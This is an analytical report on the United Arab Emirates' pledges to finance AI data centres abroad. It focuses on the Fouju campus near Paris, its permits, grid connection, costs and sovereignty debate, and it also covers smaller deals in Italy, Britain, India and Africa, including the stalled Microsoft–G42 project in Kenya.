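# UAE investment in AI abroad: the French campus, the Africa pledge and competition with Saudi Arabia

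## Who invests for the UAE, and how a pledge becomes a working data centre

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven monarchies on the Gulf, of which Abu Dhabi is the largest and the richest in oil. Since 2025 the UAE has offered to finance or build artificial intelligence (AI) infrastructure in other countries, mostly data centres, which are buildings full of computers where companies train AI models and run them for users. Its largest offer, €30–50 billion, went to France. It has also offered $1 billion to African countries and made agreements with Italy, the United Kingdom and India. The French and African figures are not directly comparable, because the French offer covers chips and staff training as well as a building, while the agency in charge of the African one normally lends money to buyers of Emirati goods. Other offers are stated as electrical capacity or computing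 power instead of money. Most of the offers began as pledges, which were publicly announced sums or capacities that no contract yet required anyone to deliver.

### The Emirati bodies

MGX invests for the UAE by buying shares. Abu Dhabi's council for AI and advanced technology announced MGX's creation in March 2024, according to the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its founding partners were Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and the AI company G42. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs MGX. It has stakes in the AI developers OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and together with partners it bought the American company Aligned Data Centers, according to Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*.

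MGX's first fund closed in July 2026 with $49 billion in commitments, which are investors' promises to provide money on request. Much of it comes from outside Abu Dhabi. The National (2026) reported investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, and Semafor mentioned other regional sovereign wealth funds. So part of the money MGX invests may belong to other investors.

G42 builds and runs computing systems, supplying both the equipment and the staff. It started in 2018 under Royal Group, Sheikh Tahnoon's private holding company, which still controlled it in 2024, according to International Intrigue's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE AI firm after secret US government talks*. Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42* reports that Mubadala gained a stake in 2020 by merging two of its technology companies into G42, and that the American private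 equity firm Silver Lake bought shares for $800 million in 2021. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024.

Khazna, one of the companies Mubadala handed over, puts up the buildings. It is a wholesale data-centre company, which means it rents space with power and cooling to tenants who bring their own computers. S&P Global (2025) dates it to 2012 and names the American operator Equinix among its tenants. G42 owns the majority. MGX and Silver Lake took minority stakes in March 2025, when the telecoms group e& left (Khazna, 2025). MEED reported that e& sold its 40% stake for $2.2 billion.

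G42, MGX and Khazna are separate companies with much the same people behind them. Sheikh Tahnoon chaired G42's board when Silver Lake invested, and the head of Mubadala also sat on it. G42 helped to found MGX, which owns part of Khazna. An announcement that names all three is therefore weaker evidence than three independent commitments, and adding up their investments risks counting the same money twice.

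By contrast, the Abu Dhabi Exports Office (ADEX), part of a state body called the Abu Dhabi Fund for Development, provides export finance. It lends foreign governments the price of goods from UAE manufacturers, such as fire engines for Tanzania, and, as the Abu Dhabi Media Office explains, pays the manufacturer directly. The money can therefore stay in the UAE, while the foreign government receives the equipment and owes the debt. ADEX also guarantees credit that others extend. In GTR's *ADEX*, its director put its 2024 export financing at more than AED 4 billion (about $1.1 billion) across all sectors and more than 40 markets. The $1 billion for Africa is thus about one ordinary year's business for the office. The fund's director-general said he wants the programme to "empower UAE enterprises", according to Gulf News' *UAE launches $1 billion 'AI for Development' initiative*.

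### The stages and their proofs

A data centre on its way to completion leaves a trail of documents, and the documents are a better guide than the speeches.

| Stage | Document that proves it | Usual way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Framework agreement | Text or joint statement in which governments state shared aims | Parties, sums and dates never follow |
| Named parties and a legal company | Entry in a company register, with shareholders | The "consortium" never becomes a company, or the company has no capital |
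| Site and permits | Title or lease, environmental authorisation, building permit | Objections, a lawsuit, a local plan that forbids the use |
| Grid connection | Signed connection contract with megawatts and dates | A long queue, or a reservation that the developer never uses |
| Chips and export licence | US licence where the rules require one, then an order and delivery | A late or smaller licence, or a shortage of parts |
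| Committed money and customers | Priced construction contract, loan agreement, signed lease of capacity | Lenders hold back, or a customer takes less than the "up to" figure |
| Operation | Commissioning notice and metered consumption | The building opens with few computers in it |

These steps can happen in a different order. For the French campus at Fouju, near Paris, the grid contract came seven months before the building permit, according to *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), a timeline kept by the local authority, Brie des Rivières et Châteaux. The evidence also became more specific as the project advanced. In February 2025 the public knew only of "a consortium of Franco-Emirati champions", in the words of an AFP report quoted by the trade outlet DCD. By July 2026 the prefect had issued orders naming a separate company for each of three data centres. Such special-purpose companies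 exist to own or run one asset, which lets lenders secure a loan on that asset alone.

Most of the hard evidence on failure concerns the grid. In France a project first obtains a right of access from RTE, the operator of the high-voltage network, and later signs a contract for the works. RTE's *Raccordement de l'industrie* (2025) counted more than 140 industrial projects, including data centres, with rights to 21 GW. Fewer than 15% of projects with such rights had signed the works contract. By the end of that year the contracted total for new projects had grown to about 30 GW, but RTE (2025) still found them slow to materialise. In the Paris region, RTE (2026) listed 640 MW of data centres already connected, 8 GW of connections in progress and 7 GW under study. Britain's queue is longer. Capacity reported that an official at the energy regulator Ofgem estimated it at 100 GW and said that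 not all of it would get a connection.

Figures for Europe as a whole suggest that roughly half of such a queue will be built by 2030. In *Overcoming energy constraints is key to delivering on Europe's data centre goals* (2025), the International Energy Agency (IEA) put announced projects at about 130% of the capacity already installed, and expected capacity to grow by 70% between 2024 and 2030. Long waits for grid connections are a large part of the reason for the gap. A data centre takes one or two years to build, but developers in the main hubs, including Paris, wait seven to ten years on average for a connection.

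France has since opened a fast track for a small number of suitable sites, and RTE (2026) named the Fouju project as the first to use it. RTE's standard form for large pre-selected sites, reproduced in Dunkerque-Port's *Engagement de raccordement* (2026), starts with blanks for the applicant's legal form, registration number and authorised signatory. A completed and signed copy therefore proves both the grid commitment and the existence of a company to hold it.

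Chips are harder for outsiders to check. Shipping advanced AI chips to a named buyer or country requires an export licence from the US government, which does not normally publish individual licences, so outsiders depend on what officials and companies choose to announce. UAE companies and their Saudi competitor, Humain, need licences for chips they use at home. Whether a site abroad needs one depends on where the chips go and who will control them. A licence does not guarantee delivery, because high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, is in short supply, and the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027.

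A contract that sets a price and identifies who will pay it is evidence that pledged money has been committed. Campus IA, the project company at Fouju, has hired the builder Eiffage for a substation and shared works at more than €120 million, according to Clemessy's *Campus AI* (2026). That is small compared with the headline figure, but Campus IA is now contractually committed to paying it.

### Gigawatts, grid capacity and IT load

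Developers describe data centres in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW) of electrical power because power, more than floor space, limits how many computers a site can hold. One gigawatt is 1,000 MW, about the output of one nuclear reactor. Grid capacity is the most power a site may draw from the grid, and IT load is the part that reaches the computers after cooling and other losses.

Suppose a hypothetical site has a grid capacity of 100 MW and draws 1.25 MW for every 1 MW that reaches its computers, a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE). The computers can then use at most 100 ÷ 1.25 = 80 MW. If, after a year, tenants have filled half the halls and their machines run at three quarters of their rated power, the computers use 80 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 30 MW and the site draws 30 × 1.25 = 37.5 MW. The owner can still truthfully advertise a capacity of 100 MW or 80 MW.

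Overheads vary widely. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts cooling alone at about 7% of consumption at efficient large sites and over 30% at less efficient company ones. Dividing by the PUE can also overstate the power available for computing, because the ratio does not show how much electrical capacity the operator must hold in reserve against breakdowns (Uptime Institute, 2026).

Data centres can draw far less power than their grid connections allow. The eight French data centres that RTE had connected since 2016 had a combined capacity of 800 MW but drew at most 120 MW at the end of 2024. Some of this gap is normal because operators book power before their chips arrive. A site's capacity jumps when a new phase opens and its consumption follows later, a pattern that Computer Weekly found in data from large sites. RTE's total does not separate capacity that is filling slowly from capacity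 that nobody will ever use. Low consumption in the first year or two is therefore weak evidence of trouble, though a grid contract does not show that a site is doing any computing.

### What a headline sum contains

The sum announced for France was to pay for a 1 GW data centre, chips, talent development and data embassies. The building and its substation stay in the host country for decades. The chips most likely come from Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chip design, and a tenant, rather than the campus's owners, may buy them.

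The money also comes from several sources, both shareholders and lenders. Campus IA's shareholders are MGX, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, the French AI company Mistral and Nvidia, so even the equity is only partly Emirati. Data centres now cost more than companies can pay for themselves, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, and the pace of construction depends on capital markets. If shareholders put up a fifth of the money for a €10 billion campus, for example, and lenders the rest, an Emirati fund with half the shares would contribute €1 billion. A press release could still describe the project as a €10 billion Emirati investment.

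In September 2026 Abu Dhabi Global Market, the emirate's financial centre, reported more than $100 billion of AI-focused capital. Dina (2026), in *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?*, noted that the centre's release called the money "deployed" in one part and "held" in another, so some of it may not have been used yet. About half of the total was MGX's fund, and the category also included a reinsurance agreement.

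### Data embassies and sovereign AI

A data embassy is a data centre in one country whose contents stay under the law of another. After large cyberattacks in 2007, Estonia looked for a safe place abroad for copies of its state registers, and in 2017 it set the precedent by signing an agreement with Luxembourg to keep them there under Estonian control. Monaco did the same in 2021. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes such treaties from host laws like Bahrain's, under which a country lets foreign law apply in designated data centres. A treaty gives stronger protection, close to that of a diplomatic mission, but a host law is quicker to use. Saudi Arabia has also drafted a host law.

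G42 wants to sell data embassies to foreign governments. Its offer combines an agreement between states on whose law applies with a system named Greenshield, which controls who can log in, how data moves and what auditors can inspect. G42 compares sovereignty to a flag that travels with the computing work, and markets its product as the "de-facto model" for sovereign AI worldwide. However, *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (Semafor, January 2026) found that countries had yet to adopt data embassies widely.

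G42 uses "sovereign AI" to mean a legal and operational status in which the customer's law governs the data, wherever the machines are and whoever owns them. This definition suits a company with a 5 GW campus under development at home and more space than the UAE government could fill. A country that hosts a data centre usually uses the phrase to mean that the machines are on its own soil. RTE and Campus IA both presented Fouju as a gain for French digital sovereignty, although an Emirati fund is a shareholder and an American company supplies the chips. The two meanings can conflict if the UAE places a data embassy inside a French campus, because that part of the campus would add to France's data-centre capacity but Emirati law would govern the data held there.

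Even with legal control of its data, a government still depends on its provider and host in practice. The World Economic Forum warns of lock-in to a single provider, and of hosts that run short of capacity and restrict what their guests can use. G42 presents its embassies as a hedge against natural disasters and cybercrime, but the IEA notes that attackers have targeted data centres in conflict zones over the past year. A government that moves its records to the Gulf avoids some risks at home but takes on the region's risks.

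## The French campus at Fouju: from a €30–50 billion pledge to building permits

Less than nineteen months after the UAE's pledge to France, Campus IA had a building permit for three of the eleven data centres it plans at Fouju, a village of 650 people south-east of Paris. It also had a grid contract, environmental authorisations and a first customer. The size of the Emirati share is still not public, and there is no clear confirmation that construction has begun.

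### From a framework to a company and a site

President Emmanuel Macron and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, announced the partnership on 6 February 2025. The framework agreement foresaw a data centre of up to 1 GW, with chips, training and data embassies; the companies and the site came later. Campus IA's *Dossier de concertation publique* (2025), which the company prepared for a public consultation, describes the agreement as a guarantee that the campus would include a "sovereign cloud", meaning storage on French soil. It also promises that the site will apply French law, but its list of planned buildings includes no data embassy, and the embassies remain a pledge for now.

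On 19 May 2025, MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia announced a joint venture at Choose France, a yearly summit at Versailles where the government presents foreign investments. The planned capacity of the campus rose from 1 GW to 1.4 GW. The partners had looked at 55 possible sites with guidance from state officials, and they chose Fouju because it offered about 70 hectares beside two 400,000-volt power lines. The land belonged to the local authority, Brie des Rivières et Châteaux, which had long set it aside for business use and had once expected warehouses there.

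Campus IA and the grid operator RTE asked the Commission nationale du débat public (CNDP), which oversees public debate on large projects, for a consultation, although French law does not require data centre developers to go before it. The CNDP appointed two independent supervisors for the consultation, which ran from 13 October to 23 November 2025. In their report, *Bilan de la concertation*, the supervisors Durand and Gillard (2025) called turnout moderate, with 135 people at the opening meeting and 85 at the closing one.

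The authorities had already broken off a separate inquiry into the village's land-use plan that autumn, after an ecological survey found a corn bunting, a protected bird, on the land. The developers changed the boundary of the project, and a second round of the inquiry began in November.

### What the permits cover

RTE signed the grid contract on 26 January 2026, and three commissioners held a public inquiry from 30 April to 30 May. The remaining approvals followed that summer, according to the timeline of Brie des Rivières et Châteaux: the new land-use plan on 23 July, the environmental authorisations on 29 July and the building permit on 28 August. The permit covers three data centres, a training building, a technical building, a substation and roads, and allows the owner to divide the land into plots. The timeline does not list the sale of the land.

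The other eight data centres have no such permission yet. The inquiry covered the whole site, but each data centre needs its own environmental authorisation, mainly because of its backup generators, and the prefect's orders apply only to DC1, DC2 and DC4. Campus IA expects to open those three in early 2028 and the later buildings from 2029.

Brie des Rivières et Châteaux's schedule lists the start of works for September 2026, but this does not prove that builders are on the site. Arnaud Bonnet, a Green member of parliament for Seine-et-Marne, said in May 2026 that construction had just begun, according to the transcript in the Assemblée nationale's *Implantation d'un datacenter en Seine-et-Marne*, but the building permit was still three months away. He may have meant the work of archaeologists, who started digging on 15 hectares that month and expect to continue until the end of the year.

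The project has otherwise kept to its timetable. In December 2025, Durand and Gillard were already giving September 2026 as the start of work and early 2028 as the opening date. That leaves about sixteen months for construction, which is short but within the one to two years a data centre usually takes.

### Cost and ownership

When the CNDP appointed the supervisors, it noted public estimates of the total cost between €15 billion and €50 billion. Campus IA gave a range of €30–50 billion during the consultation. In its file, it estimated the finished campus at about €50 billion, including the shared infrastructure, the data centres, and the servers and chips inside them. The company put the first phase at about €8 billion, close to the €8.5 billion reported at the launch.

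The first phase therefore has 27% of the data centres but only 16% of the cost. The later buildings may be larger, or the €8 billion may leave out many of the chips that tenants will install. Durand and Gillard divide the €8 billion into €4 billion for the three data centres with their computing equipment and €4 billion for the training building, support facilities and substation. The second figure looks too high. Eiffage's contract, the only large one that is public, is worth little more than €120 million and already covers a substation with a final output of 1.4 GW, according to Pattanaik's *Eiffage wins $140m contract to build power substation for Campus AI site* (2026). Unless very large contracts are still to come, the split is probably wrong.

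Campus IA says the money will come from its shareholders' capital, further fundraising at key stages and bank loans. It does not give an amount for any of these, name a bank or state the size of each of the four partners' stakes. It calls Bpifrance a "significant" shareholder, while Compare the Cloud's *French NGOs move to block €30bn data centre* calls it a minority shareholder. Some participants in the consultation assumed that foreign shareholders held a majority. That is likely, since two of the four partners are foreign and one of them is the fund behind the original pledge, but the Emirati share is not public.

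Politicians have nevertheless given figures for it. In *Centre de données à Fouju*, a 2025 written question in the Assemblée nationale, the left-wing member Arnaud Saint-Martin attributed €50 billion to MGX, out of €109 billion that he linked to the Franco-Emirati agreement. Bonnet put the figure at €40 billion in May 2026. Neither figure fits Campus IA's account, in which the €50 billion is the combined spending of everyone who builds or installs anything on the site, including data-centre operators and cloud companies.

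Much of the €50 billion may come from others because Campus IA acts as a specialised landlord. It buys and prepares the land, brings in high-voltage power, fibre, water and roads, and charges the operators who move in for energy, connections, security and maintenance. Any chips those operators buy count towards the total.

### How 1 GW, 1,400 MW and 850 MW fit together

The published capacities differ mainly because they measure different things.

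| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1 GW | Upper limit in the framework of February 2025 |
| 1,400 MW | Grid capacity of the finished campus |
| 700 MW | Grid capacity of the first connection |
| About 1,200 MW | Total power the finished campus would need |
| About 850 MW | IT load of the finished campus |

The first connection, under the fast-track procedure, is for 700 MW, half the advertised capacity. RTE will build a new substation on the two existing lines, with a layout that would allow it to deliver the full 1,400 MW. The second 700 MW depends on RTE fitting those lines with higher-capacity cables after the first stage.

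The regional environmental authority's figure of 850 MW is most likely the IT load. *Projet Campus IA* (2026), a set of slides by anonymous opponents, gives 848 MW for the computers and 1,200 MW for the whole site. By those figures, the campus would draw about 1.4 MW for every 1 MW that reaches a computer. That is a large overhead for a new site, but Campus IA has chosen air cooling for the first phase, which saves water but uses more electricity. The 200 MW of grid capacity beyond the site's total need would be a margin.

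### Customers, and a plan for 3 GW

Participants in the consultation worried that no operator had made a firm commitment. Mistral became the first to do so on 1 June 2026, when it secured up to 200 MW of computing capacity. If that figure refers to IT load, it is a little under a quarter of the finished campus. The deal is real progress, but "up to" means Mistral can take less, and because Mistral is also a shareholder, its commitment is weaker evidence of outside demand than one from an unaffiliated company would be.

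According to Compare the Cloud, a Bpifrance representative told a parliamentary hearing in July 2026 that American companies accounted for most of the interest in the plots. None of these companies has publicly taken a plot.

A plan to expand to as much as 3 GW across France, more than twice Fouju's capacity, was also announced in June 2026. The expansion is still a pledge. The grid contract, the prefect's orders and the building permit cover only Fouju, and the second 700 MW there still requires stronger power lines.

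### The dispute over sovereignty

Campus IA defends the project mainly on grounds of digital sovereignty. It points out that foreign servers hold more than 80% of the data of French citizens and companies, and presents the campus as a way to bring some of that data to France. Saint-Martin attacked this argument in January 2026 in an oral question in the Assemblée nationale, *Centre de données à Fouju* (also the title of his written question). He said that the money was mostly foreign, that Nvidia supplied the most critical technology, and that the American technology giants were waiting to use the site. He thought Bpifrance and Mistral were there to make the project look French, and added that Mistral's own capital was no longer French. He also asked how the state would keep control of sensitive data, such as the armed forces ministry's, in a building it might share with those companies.

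Édouard Geffray, the education minister, replied on behalf of a colleague. He said that data in France would come under European law and that France had plentiful low-carbon electricity. He did not discuss the shareholders' rights or the origin of the chips, and Saint-Martin complained that the answer was too short to show the government's position.

The two men were mostly talking about different things. Geffray was right that a server's location affects which law applies to it, but American law can also require American companies to hand over data they store abroad. A French hospital that rents computing from an American tenant at Fouju would still face that risk. Durand and Gillard asked Campus IA to explain how it would protect data against such demands, and to separate its arguments about security and resilience from those about sovereignty. They also suggested a plainer name than "campus",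 such as "network of data centres".

Emirati ownership also raises the question of how much control the French state has over the project. Campus IA says that Bpifrance's shareholding gives the state oversight and direct influence. Even a small stake could do this if it came with a veto over tenants or a sale of the company. Without such rights, it might give the state little more than a say in discussions. The shareholders' agreement, which would show what rights Bpifrance has, is not public.

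The objection about chips is strong but has little to do with the UAE. A campus with only French shareholders would probably buy from Nvidia too, because Europe has no comparable supplier. EGE (2026), a report from a French school of economic intelligence, describes the contradiction as widespread among French data centres: their promoters speak of sovereignty while most of the operators, capital and technology come from abroad.

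Supporters make a more modest case. Jean-Louis Thieriot, a conservative member of parliament, argued that hosting data centres at home protects French and European data from foreign access and strengthens France's position with the major powers. Energy minister Maud Bregeon called it hypocritical to use data centres while leaving other countries to host them. They have a point, since France can tax, inspect and regulate a building at Fouju but not one in Virginia. But control over a building is a smaller benefit than a supply of computing power for French users, and the only visible evidence of that supply so far is Mistral's 200 MW.

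### Local objections and the lawsuits

Local opponents have focused on the project's electricity use, generators and chemicals. The regional environmental authority called the project's scale "extraordinary", according to *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report published by Terra Daily in June 2026. Compare the Cloud puts the campus's electricity consumption at up to 10.5 TWh a year, against 7 TWh for the national rail network. Bonnet asked how many homes and shops would lose power during a heatwave or a cold spell.

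The figure of 10.5 TWh is a ceiling, since a site would use that much only if it drew 1,200 MW in every hour of the year. RTE told the news service Montel that data centres connected in the past two or three years use about 20% of the capacity they asked for. At that rate the finished campus would draw 280 MW and use about 2.5 TWh a year. Even the ceiling is about an eighth of the 89 TWh that France exported, net of imports, in 2024. Bregeon answered Bonnet that RTE studies every connection and that France will invest €100 billion in its networks by 2040. Campus IA's file contains a more specific safeguard. RTE can temporarily limit a new user's power until it has reinforced the grid, so the campus could be the first to lose supply in a local shortage.

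The finished campus would have 613 generators with a combined capacity of 4.6 GW. That is more than three times what the site could draw from the grid, so the figure probably measures the heat in the fuel, as French permits do. The electrical output would then be less than half as much. Compare the Cloud reports that the generators need 30,000 tonnes of fuel per year, but in the opponents' slides that is the amount stored. Bonnet said the operators would test the generators for several hours a month, releasing fine particles and carbon monoxide. Campus IA promises short, scheduled tests, particle filters and a fuel made from vegetable oil that it says cuts carbon emissions by more than 80%. Compare the Cloud reports that the generators could still use conventional diesel.

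Campus IA's closed-circuit air cooling will take no water from local sources in the first phase, and the company has promised not to draw on the Champigny aquifer, though later buildings may use recycled industrial water. Bonnet claimed that construction alone would take 200,000 cubic metres of groundwater. The environmental authority was concerned that fluid in the cooling circuit could leak in tiny amounts and release persistent pollutants, which Bonnet identified as PFAS, synthetic chemicals that barely break down in nature. Campus IA has not resolved this concern. Bregeon defended the inquiry and the grid studies in her reply but did not mention PFAS.

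The authority also pointed to the site's waste heat, because Campus IA could recover only part of it. The company has discussed piping some to a planned prison next door, to greenhouses and to the heating network of nearby Melun, but these ideas were still awaiting feasibility studies at the time of the consultation.

The project promises few jobs relative to the investment. Campus IA expects several hundred direct jobs in the long run, more than 1,000 indirect ones and up to 1,000 workers during construction. The supervisors' report puts the direct jobs at 500, or €100 million of investment per job. LaFibre.info (2025), a contribution to the consultation from a French website about internet networks, questioned the 500 figure and asked for a breakdown. Other participants wanted guarantees of local hiring and a way to hold the company to its figures. The local authorities would also receive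 property and business taxes, though some residents doubted the amounts because data centres can obtain exemptions.

France Nature Environnement (FNE), a federation of environmental groups, has led the opposition. Its Paris-region branch started a petition, GreenVoice's *Non au projet de DataCenter de Fouju (77) !*. Soon after the prefect issued his authorisations in July 2026, FNE went to court over the generators, leaks of cooling fluid and waste heat. Atlantico's *Quand les recours paralysent l'avenir* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the challengers, counted four new cases on 9 October, bringing the total to five. There were six by 23 October, according to Blot's *Réduire l'empreinte environnementale et climatique d'un méga centre de données*.

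FNE is the only clearly identified claimant, and the status of the six cases is unclear. In French administrative law, a challenge does not automatically suspend a permit. The claimant has to ask a judge for a suspension and show both urgency and serious doubt about the permit's legality. Unless a judge grants one, Campus IA can build while the cases continue, at the risk that a court later annuls the permit.

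## Deals with Italy, the United Kingdom, India and African countries

The UAE's other offers abroad are less firmly documented than the French campus at Fouju, which has permits. In Italy, Britain and India, they consist of letters of intent, joint statements and company announcements. In Africa, they consist of a stalled data centre in Kenya and a financing programme that had no publicly known borrower a year after its launch.

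### Italy, the United Kingdom and India

Italy received the largest pledge, $40 billion of Emirati investment, which Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed announced during a state visit to Rome in February 2025. The pledge covers several industries, with no published share for AI. The Italian energy company Eni signed a separate letter of intent with MGX and G42 for data centres with a total IT load of up to 1 GW.

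In July 2025 Eni and Khazna agreed heads of terms, the main points of a contract still to be written, for a joint venture to build the first 500 MW of a data centre campus at Ferrera Erbognone in Lombardy. Eni has a gas-fired power station there, which could shorten the campus's wait for a grid connection. Eni has promised to capture the carbon dioxide from generating the campus's power, so the campus's claim to clean electricity depends on capture equipment.

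The British case is the weakest of the three. Under a 2021 investment partnership, Mubadala was to invest £10 billion over five years in technology, infrastructure, health care and clean energy. The agreement predates the current race to build AI data centres and does not require anyone to build one in Britain. The two governments have since named AI as an area of cooperation, but that statement is at most a framework agreement.

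India's deal is smaller and more specific. When Sheikh Mohamed visited Delhi in January 2026, the two governments announced that G42 and C-DAC, India's state computing centre, had agreed in principle to set up a supercomputing cluster in India. The governments also agreed to explore data embassies. In February, at an AI summit in Delhi, G42 and the American chipmaker Cerebras announced a supercomputer that would run in India under Indian rules, with a capacity of 8 exaflops, or eight billion billion calculations per second.

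That figure makes the machine sound larger than it is. An earlier Cerebras supercomputer with the same rating consisted of 64 units drawing roughly 25 kW each. If the Indian one is similar, its computers need less than 2 MW, while the first grid connection at Fouju is 700 MW. A machine that small fits into an existing data centre, so it avoids most of the obstacles that delay a campus. It would be useful to Indian researchers, but it is more an equipment purchase than an infrastructure programme.

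### The $1 billion for Africa

Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, announced the "AI for Development" initiative at the G20 summit in Johannesburg on 22 November 2025. ADEX carries it out with the UAE's foreign aid agency. Ghanem's *UAE announces $1 billion initiative to expand AI infrastructure across Africa* reports that Saeed Al Hajeri, a minister of state, promised African countries computing power, technical expertise and partnerships. He described the plan as "not experimental work, but practical delivery".

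The most detailed public account of the money is The National's *Adex leads joint UAE-Africa initiative leveraging AI to advance development* (2025), an article produced in partnership with ADEX's parent fund. It describes two channels. One is export credit, ADEX's usual business. The other is a new Multilateral Innovation Fund for blended finance, in which a public investor accepts more of the risk so that development banks and private investors will join. The UAE's initial capital in this fund is "projected" at $1 billion. If that is the same $1 billion as in the announcement, it is unclear from the article whether the export credit would come out of it or be additional. The article does not mention grants, although the aid agency's involvement makes some possible.

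ADEX had already financed this kind of project in Angola. In February 2023 it agreed to lend the Angolan government AED 330 million (about $90 million) for two data centres and a national cloud platform, according to Eye of Riyadh's *Abu Dhabi Exports Office highlights strategic role in Angola* (2025). The supplier was Presight, an Abu Dhabi data company in the G42 group. Standard Chartered, a British bank, took part in the financing, and the UAE's state credit insurer supported it. The package also included an analytical platform, and one of the data centres was a backup for the other, according to TRENDS MENA's *ADEO signs $121m green finance agreements with Angola*. At that price, $1 billion would pay for about eleven such packages, but not for a campus like Fouju, where the first phase alone should cost about €8 billion.

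The programme's target sectors have changed. At the launch, ADEX named education, agriculture and infrastructure, while Al Hajeri added health care, digital identity and adaptation to climate change. A year later the five sectors were education, agriculture, energy and the environment, health care, and digital infrastructure. There is no public list of eligible countries. Gulf News described the programme as dedicated to Africa, but it has more recently been described as a programme for developing countries with a particular focus on Africa.

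For 2026, ADEX planned to settle lists of projects with African governments, find co-investors for the fund and start designing "Smart Resilient Future Zones", where Emirati companies would develop tools for farming and education with local ministries and telecoms operators. On 18 November 2026 it presented the initiative at an event on Yas Island in Abu Dhabi. The topics still included ways to finance technology projects, according to *أبوظبي تستعرض مبادرة بمليار دولار لدعم الذكاء الاصطناعي في إفريقيا* (حماد, 2026), a CNN Business Arabic article. No loan, borrower or site under the initiative had clearly been made public by then, so it remains a pledge, though an experienced agency is in charge of it.

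ADEX's parent, the Abu Dhabi Fund for Development, can go further than this when it has a partner. That same week it signed its first cooperation agreement with Mozambique, worth $500 million, according to *«أبوظبي للتنمية» يوقع اتفاقية تعاون في موزمبيق* (2026) in the Emirati daily الإمارات اليوم. The agreement covers national development priorities in general, so it should not count towards the AI pledge. But it specifies a recipient government and a sum, and the AI initiative has no public equivalent.

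A slow first year is not unusual for such programmes. The African Development Bank and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) launched an "AI 10 Billion Initiative" in Nairobi in February 2026. Eight months later, their staff were still meeting to move it into delivery, according to UNDP (2026).

### Microsoft and G42 in Kenya

The $1 billion data-centre plan for Kenya is a separate, older project, which Microsoft and G42 announced in May 2024 during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington. The UAE's investment ministry had signed a digital infrastructure agreement with Kenya that March, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft and G42 announce $1 billion digital investment in Kenya*. G42 was to build a campus at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley, and run it on geothermal power. Microsoft would use the campus to offer its Azure cloud services in East Africa.

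The companies and Kenya's technology ministry set out these plans in a letter of intent, ESG News reported. The data centre was due to open within 24 months of the definitive agreements, which were still to be negotiated. G42's announcement said it would "lead the arrangement" of the initial $1 billion investment, which could mean raising money from other investors.

Two years later the developers had not started construction, and the project was unlikely to go ahead, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026). The site is in an industrial park owned by KenGen, the state electricity producer, according to Global Voices' *From blooms to bytes* (2026), so land was probably not the obstacle.

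Ruto blamed a lack of electricity. He told Kenyans in Doha in November 2025 that the country had 2,300 MW and one data centre would need 1,000 MW, so "we have to shut down half the country" (Kimani, 2026, *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns*). He also said Kenya was cutting power to some users between 5 pm and 10 pm to keep the grid stable.

His comparison is roughly correct for the finished campus, but not for the phase that was meant to open first. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's massive Kenya AI data center* gives 100 MW for that phase and 1 GW as a long-term goal. Kenya has between 3,000 and 3,200 MW of installed capacity, and its demand peaked at 2,444 MW in January 2026. The full gigawatt would take about a third of the country's capacity. The first phase would take 3%, or about a tenth of what the Olkaria power stations produce. That would strain a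 grid that already sheds load in the evening, but it would not require switching off half the country. Another company, Nxtra, began building a 44 MW data centre near Nairobi in September 2025.

Money better explains why the first phase failed. Microsoft and G42 asked the Kenyan government to commit to paying for a set amount of computing capacity every year, and the talks broke down when the government could not guarantee as much as Microsoft wanted, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026). Developers want such a guarantee because lenders will treat it as future income, but it shifts the risk of unused capacity to the buyer. If Kenya had promised to pay for 20 MW, for example, and its ministries had used only 5 MW, taxpayers would have paid for 15 MW of idle machines each year.

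Kenya's National Treasury seems to have seen that risk. Officials told Semafor that the technology ministry sent the Treasury a funding proposal for the project in 2025, and the Treasury did not approve it. Ruto also had a political reason to talk about power shortages instead of payment terms. He was promoting a plan to raise $38 billion for energy and other large projects, partly by selling state assets, and he faces an election in 2027.

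The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* reported in May 2026 that nobody had formally cancelled the plan. John Tanui, a senior official at the information ministry, said that talks were continuing. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, denied that the project was suspended and said the government still aimed for 10,000 MW of generating capacity by 2030. That would require more than tripling the country's capacity in about four years. Bloomberg's sources thought the companies might build something smaller.

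The signs since then have been poor. In September, *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) called the data centre Microsoft's most stalled African project. In October, Microsoft said it would close part of its engineering centre in Nairobi but remained committed to Kenya (*Kenya*, allAfrica, 2026). The engineering centre is not directly connected with Olkaria, but Microsoft is investing elsewhere on the continent. In April it announced $329 million for South Africa, where it already has data centres to expand.

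### The debate over AI finance for developing countries

The case for foreign finance starts with Africa's shortage of computing capacity. Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) reports that the continent has 0.6% of the world's data-centre capacity and that only 5% of African businesses say they have the affordable AI they need. The African Development Bank projects that broad adoption of AI could add up to $1 trillion to African economies, though such projections depend heavily on their assumptions.

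Kenya also shows why private investment may not fill the gap. Microsoft would not risk having too few customers there. An export-credit agency can take on some of that risk by lending to a government over many years, but only if the government is willing to borrow. A treasury that refuses to guarantee purchases from Microsoft may be just as reluctant to borrow from Abu Dhabi.

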